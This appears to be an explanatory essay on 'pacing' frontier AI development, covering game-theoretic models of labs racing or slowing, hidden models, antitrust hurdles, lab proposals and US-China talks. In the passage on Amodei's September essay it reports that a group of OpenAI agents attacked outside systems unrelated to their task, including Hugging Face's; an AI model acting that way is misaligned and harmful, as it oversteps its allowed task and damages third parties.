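*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable of the two firms' models stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

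A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival does. Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both move up with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they are never in danger. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face a hazard, λ. For simplicity, take λ to be the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing is then better for both firms only if

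λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this level, no agreement to pace can last, because a firm earns more when both firms race than it would by pacing. If it breaks the agreement and races, it earns at least that much whatever its rival does.

A higher level of hazard can make a firm slow down even if its rival never does. The firm then gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival is not slowing in return. But if it is ahead, its own speed determines the danger, so slowing for a while still pays if

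λ > (1 − g)α

Between the two levels, pacing and racing are both stable outcomes, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do.

For example, suppose full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the threshold is half of full speed. Racing is then the only possible outcome if the hazard is below 5 percent a year, and constant racing can't be sustained if it is above 10 percent. At 7 percent, with future profits discounted at 12 percent a year, each firm's future is worth about 14 times its current yearly profit if both pace and 11 times if both race, but they could still end up racing.

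A hazard that is low by this standard may still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms in the model race forever, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the public's losses.

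Faster safety progress makes a joint slowdown easier because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If the threshold in the example rose at three quarters of full speed, both critical levels would halve, and a hazard of 7 percent would be enough to rule out constant racing. If it rose at a quarter of full speed, the same hazard would be too low for any pacing. Public money for safety research could therefore make a joint slowdown possible even if it did not pay any developer to wait. It might not be enough, though, because when danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

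Firms can also wait too long to pause. In the example with a 7 percent hazard, two equal firms that are already above the threshold would pause if safety could catch up within about two years and three months. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because during a pause they are still exposed to the danger of their existing models and their profits do not grow.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

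Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how fast a lab is moving. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. Each firm keeps to a slower pace as long as its rival appears to, and races forever once it discovers that its rival has been racing. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and then keeps the lead it has built.

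The table applies their formulas to the earlier example and to one in which firms gain mostly at each other's expense. The hazard is 7 percent in the last column. If both firms move at the same speed, their profits grow equally fast in the two examples.

| | Growth from own full speed (% a year) | Loss from rival's full speed (% a year) | Hazard needed for pacing (% a year) | Hazard that rules out constant racing (% a year) | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
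|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rivalry | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 years |
| Intense rivalry | 100 | 90 | 5 | 50 | 7 months |

Intense rivalry makes racing much harder to escape, even though pacing is no less valuable to the two firms together. A few months of secrecy can then be enough to ruin an agreement. A government that reserves its contracts for the leading lab intensifies the rivalry. Secrecy rules that keep labs from disclosing new capabilities would also let a firm race undetected for longer.

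Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs, such as staff from METR, could shorten it. This would help only if rivals, or a regulator they trusted, learned what the evaluators found.

### What one lab can achieve alone

A voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold in Gan's model, where each lab picks one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival by racing in the future, and that threat can sustain their agreement. But their model has only two firms, and a larger group might find it harder to detect cheating or agree on a response.

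When one of Gan's three labs slows alone to the best joint pace, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. Milder restraint is also less effective when one lab acts alone. If one lab cuts its research share from 50 to 10 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10 percent.

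If one lab slows down, its rivals might even speed up. When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's ordinary business. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times each lab's ordinary business. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times, so with three labs, a small change in one lab's speed doesn't affect the others'.

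### From an open letter to a speed limit

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no single company or country can slow down alone. Their request does not mention China or export controls, but an international effort that left China out would not address this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

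Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, but he argued that an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the danger.

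Amodei's plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

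*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law to govern frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is meant to slow the feedback loop that worries Amodei most, in which a lab uses each advance to speed up its research.

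Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The postponement delays the training of a new model, unlike the limited release of Mythos Preview.

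In Gan's baseline, a six-week delay reduces what a racing lab expects to own by almost 4 percent, before counting any reduction in danger. Investors do not seem to have expected such a loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought a law would soon bind Anthropic's rivals too.

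On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This plan limits how capable a model may become until its safeguards are ready, so it is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold than Amodei's waiting period, which limits how quickly a lab can use its newest model. An agreement among American labs alone would leave Chinese labs free to pass the limits, so the plan would eventually need either China's participation or a long American lead.

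The limits also need a measure that labs cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. If a lab could make its models more capable without changing their scores, it could keep racing while appearing to keep to the limits, as could a lab with a hidden model.

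### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count as one. Amodei wrote that companies would need a waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks soon became part of a lawsuit, filed in September 2026, in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The suit gives executives a reason to avoid discussing the details of a slowdown with each other, even though supporting one in public is not the same as agreeing to one.

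Antitrust law may allow more cooperation than the companies fear. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already protect joint safety work to different degrees. One possible route, which Gan mentions, is a federal law on joint research and standards, under which courts weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. This law seems more likely to cover a shared safety test than a limit on how fast each company may improve its products.

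The companies have sought more protection, asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption could be dangerous if it let companies meet in private to decide which products to delay, because they could use the same meetings to discuss prices or to keep out smaller rivals.

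A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, because labs would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with each other. But Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The companies therefore face the same suspicion whether they ask to coordinate privately or to be regulated by the government.

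There is some basis for suspecting that a speed limit would protect the leading labs. Amodei promised in September that pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every lab equally would tend to keep the leader in front. In the form of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, however, the leader waits for its rival to race to catch up before both move at the safe speed. Whether a speed limit protects the leaders therefore depends partly on whether it also applies to companies still behind the frontier.

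Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain as self-protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from liability. The liability position also answers Scott Bessent's September complaint that labs wanted to trade a slowdown for an exemption from liability.

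### Pacing with a rival country

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, their form of pacing would require the United States to wait while China caught up, which neither American officials nor Amodei has offered.

Amodei wants to slow down and stay ahead of China. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills on chip controls. Chinese commentators such as Ma Jihua, quoted earlier, are suspicious of such plans. Amodei's statements give them reason to say that his plan would preserve an American lead, although he presents that lead as a way to make caution possible.

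Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a deal that slows both sides. Chip controls could provide such a threat, but only if Washington were willing to relax them in return for an agreement it could verify. Otherwise it would have nothing to offer. But threats might increase the enmity that makes races more dangerous in the models described earlier.

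The United States could get part of the benefit of a slowdown by acting alone. In Gan's model, if a common rule could delay American labs by at most 12 months, the best pace would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. With no limit on the delay, it would fall to 6 percent. A year's delay thus brings about 40 percent of the benefit, but most estimates put the American lead at less than a year. Gan's figures also leave out any danger from Chinese labs, which an American rule would not reduce.

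Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. The United States would have to let Chinese or neutral evaluators into laboratories it treats as strategic assets, and China would have to admit American or neutral ones. Without that access, each government would have to guess what the other was hiding.

### Talks that are still open

The two governments have made some progress on sharing information. According to Amodei, the White House took steps during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, much as Bessent had proposed, and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could help contain an accident and would give officials on both sides practice in discussing AI risks. But it would not show either country how capable the other's unreleased models are, or limit how fast either one develops AI.

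The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that President Trump had rejected cooperation with China despite the progress at the summit, while announcing the voluntary accord with American companies. His refusal is consistent with the hotline if he is willing to exchange warnings but not to accept joint rules. In that case, the United States has moved a little closer to managing accidents with China but no closer to slowing down with it.

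Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20's members include the United States and China.

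The compact is still a British proposal, and none of these four subjects is a limit on speed. But disclosure and independent checks could make hidden capabilities easier to detect, which would remove one of the obstacles to pacing. Washington and Beijing might also accept them more easily than a slowdown, since signing would not require either to give up its place in the race.
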